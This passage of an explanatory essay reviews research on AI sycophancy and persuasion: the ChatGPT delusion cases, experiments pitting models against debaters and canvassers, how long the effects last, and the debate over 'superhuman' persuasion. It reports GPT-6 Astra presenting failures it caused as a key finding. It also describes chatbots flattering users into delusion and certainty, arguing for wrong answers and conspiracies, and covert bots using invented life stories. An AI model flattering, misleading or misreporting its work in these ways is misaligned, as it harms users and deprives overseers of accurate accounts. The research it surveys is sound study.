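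Musk's wording implied that persuasion caused the deaths, while Altman again stressed the users' vulnerability. In *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, Landymore objected that Altman came close to treating the deaths as an inevitable result of ChatGPT's popularity. Landymore pointed out that OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back after users complained and had then made GPT-5 more sycophantic too. The objection is fair because OpenAI controls how much its models flatter people, even if it can't choose its users.

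### Whether sycophancy counts as persuasion

Mollick and The Decoder are right that chatbots strongly influenced people without being more intelligent than them. GPT-4o made mistakes that no accountant would make, yet Torres spent up to 16 hours a day using it. Even if a sycophantic model only confirms what a user already believes, it can change their mind in a way that matters by turning a vague suspicion into complete certainty. ChatGPT also did more than agree with Torres. He had asked about simulation theory, and by his account, ChatGPT introduced the Breakers and the promise of flight.

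A sycophantic model also has no goal of its own, so it cannot steer people toward a particular belief as a propagandist would. Whether its influence counts as persuasion depends on the definition. Burtell and Woodside's definition does not require intent. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, also counts sycophancy as persuasion, because training can give a model persuasive habits even if it isn't pursuing a plan in any given conversation. But he reserves "superhuman" for AI that is meaningfully better than the best human persuaders in several respects, and the delusion cases fall far short of that. People have long drawn each other into delusions, and psychiatrists call a delusion that passes from one person to someone close to them *folie à deux*.

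AI does seem to agree more readily than humans do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. When the human consensus was that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people, described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Some participants imagined themselves in a written conflict, and others discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship than those who got replies from a less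 flattering AI. Because both groups got AI replies, the experiments don't show how either would have acted without AI, or after talking to a flattering friend.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) reports three experiments on political beliefs with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The chatbot was told to validate one group's views and challenge another's, while a third group talked to ordinary GPT-4o. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

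Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. In the last experiment, the researchers separated the effect of flattery from that of facts by having some chatbots only validate or disagree and others supply facts as well. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This strengthens the link to Altman's prediction because the sycophantic chatbots changed attitudes largely through argument, as other persuaders do. But the researchers had told these chatbots to be sycophantic, and the ordinary models had no effect on attitudes.

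Ordinary chatbots can pull people away from their first inclination. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided without AI or first talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI, a small but clear effect. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than deciding without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann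 also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and objections that people had not considered. These results make it unlikely that sycophancy is radicalizing most users, but they provide little evidence about delusion. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of 1,500 will include about one of them. The conversations in the experiment were also short and concerned practical choices, whereas Torres talked to ChatGPT for hours on end about the nature of reality. Sycophancy varies by subject too. When Anthropic examined conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance, it found sycophancy in 9% overall but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

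Conlon and Schwardmann's result is more relevant to the worry that Altman described to Cowen. Their chatbot brought the views of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it favored each person's side. This was probably good for them, since the chatbot also made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. But a model with a subtle error could also draw people toward that error, and the more people relied on it, the fewer would have an independent opinion to check it against.

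## Tests of AI against human persuaders, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a human debater has a 50% chance of increasing an opponent's agreement, the odds are 1 to 1, and raising them by 81.7% makes the chance about 64.5%. People have often misreported the result as an 81.7% rise in agreement.

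The human debaters in such studies usually had no financial reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid when they succeeded in persuading. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. As they did so, they chatted with either Claude or a person, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, at 45.7% to 35.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

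Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one point with each further question, while the humans' success rate stayed level. Quiz takers who confidently recognized that one of Claude's answers was wrong followed its advice less afterwards. Altman had told the Senate that people would adapt to AI persuasion, and these quiz takers began to do so within ten questions. But deception is unusually easy to detect in a quiz, because people already know some of the answers.

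AI did best in a covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView with GPT-4o. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, considers the experiment unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers did not randomly assign posters to a human or an AI, and nobody knows how much the bots' invented life stories helped.

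At the end of 2025, the published evidence as a whole still showed no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. That result comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. But its search for studies ended in May 2025, and much of its evidence was older. Five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven the participants read one fixed message instead of having a conversation. The average is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive newer models are in conversation.

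### AI against debaters and canvassers

In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and revised it that November. They ran four experiments in which humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or to a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

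The human persuaders included random members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The researchers also offered the experts cash bonuses of £1,000.

AI was more persuasive than every human group. It shifted attitudes by 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers, who shifted them by 6.9 points. The researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than AI was on average, but this finding is less certain than the group results because each debater had only about 18 conversations.

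The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's attitude. They could also look up what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. After using the tool, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is larger than the 10.8 pence that Clark reported from the June version of the paper.

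This result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers they believe. But Linch objects that giving away part of a pound may have little to do with how people make real donations. The firm's own figures support his objection. The firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each, and people probably think harder about giving that much of their own money than about giving up part of a bonus.

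### Why AI won

AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers think the main reason is the number of factual claims a persuader fits into a conversation. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

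This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, and the researchers had instructed AI to persuade with information. But the humans were free to choose their approach, and those who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Altman worried in 2023 about "personalized 1:1 persuasion", but the one-to-one conversation seems to matter more than the personalization. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an earlier UK study of more than 42,000 people, in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more effective than fixed messages. Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics added little, although personal information had helped GPT-4 in Salvi's debates.

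Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The AI could substantially raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, but it became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

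### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. A total of 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes a second time. People from the fourth received another £1 and decided again how much to donate. The table shows the effects of AI and human persuaders compared with the control group.

| Measure | AI | Humans |
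|---|---|---|
| Attitudes right after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Attitudes 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Donations right after the conversation | 21.3 pence | 6.6 pence |
| Donations about 4.5 months later | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

AI's effect was still larger than the humans' months later, and an effect that lasts that long is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But it had become very small. Someone who moved from 50 to 63 after talking to AI would be back at about 52 when asked again. Tyler Cowen's view that people are "pretty hard to persuade" fits these later numbers much better than the first ones.

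Studies of a single conversation may understate AI's influence, because chatbot users tend to return. Repeated conversations could sustain or increase the effect, but they could also weaken it, as they did in the quiz, where people learned to distrust Claude. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, whose effect matters more to Altman's worry about a gradual drift in people's beliefs than the effect after 14 minutes.

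### The dispute over whether this is superhuman persuasion

Clark called the results "definitive" and concluded that AI is now better than humans at persuasion in text. His case is strong for conversations between strangers, since AI beat people who persuade for a living. But the researchers didn't test anyone who was trying to persuade a friend. They also tested no top salespeople, negotiators or politicians, so the results don't show that AI can beat the best human persuaders.

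The rules of the experiments also affected the size of AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the humans from pasting in prepared arguments. A campaigner who texts voters all day can do that. Typing also slowed the humans down. Over six messages, a debater wrote about 320 words and AI wrote about 1,760. A person who talks for half of a 14-minute conversation says roughly 1,000 words, and a chatbot with a voice can't talk much faster and still be understood. AI's lead could therefore be much smaller in speech. It is still fair to count speed as part of AI's ability in text, because real chatbots are that fast.

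Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in these experiments but puts its general persuasive ability "somewhere between the median human level and median professional human level". His definition of persuasion is much broader than the one the researchers tested, and includes building relationships, capturing the public's attention and inventing new ideologies. He also gives the experiments less weight than his impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world. That impression is weak evidence about ability, since the reason could be that few people have used AI well. But he is right that changing someone's answer in a chat is only a small part of what great persuaders do.

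In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes Altman's post and calls today's models superhuman at persuasion "on paper", but finds no sign of this in politics. His evidence is that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, and Republicans, who spent about 90% of it, lost heavily. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an ad can't hold a conversation and many other things affect an election.

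Tadepalli's example of a campaign that used chatbots to text voters is more relevant. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand contacted. But in the experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, so the persuaders didn't have to win their attention.

Simon likewise thinks that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is limited because a campaign still has to pay to reach voters, even if the AI conversation costs almost nothing.

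Companies that run chatbots have much less trouble getting attention, because their users come to them with questions. A popular chatbot that favored one side, by design or by accident, would not need to get anyone to reply to a text message. Although the failures of campaigns and propagandists are good evidence about how much AI helps outsiders influence strangers, they are poor evidence about the accidental influence that Altman described to Cowen.

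### The order Altman predicted

Whether Altman got the order right also depends on AI's progress in general intelligence. By late 2026, AI was already superhuman at some intellectual tasks. It had proved famous mathematical conjectures, and OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Yet the same models were unreliable at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but none of their work was good enough for Epoch to accept without changes.

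The models did worst on open-ended tasks that involve judgment. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any of the tasks.

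"Any" makes the result sound slightly worse than it is, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that AI could usually do. The tasks also come from a single organization, but a test with a wider range of work gave a similar result. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model completed 15.8% of real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out, so the models were improving quickly from a low level.

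Ethan Mollick has called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The label, though generous, describes a model that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, which is well short of superhuman general intelligence.

If beating experts in text conversations counts as superhuman persuasion, Altman was right that it would come before superhuman general intelligence. The gap is already more than a year, counting from October 2025, when Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments. If beating paid amateurs is enough, the gap is more than two years, because the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that did so dates from October 2024. Both figures are minimums, since AI is not yet superhuman at general intelligence. But persuasion was hardly unusual in coming early, as AI's results in mathematics show.

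On Linch's broader definition, AI has reached neither threshold, so we don't yet know which will come first. The gap between them could also be short. Chatting with a willing stranger on a set topic is a fairly well-defined task, like many that AI already does very well. Persuading people in the world also means finding an audience, earning its trust and deciding what to say over months or years. Tadepalli sees the contrast between AI's results in experiments and in politics as a sign that progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones. If he is right, an AI that could do all of this better than the best humans would need much of the judgment that models still lack in Epoch's tests, and it might then be close to superhuman general intelligence.
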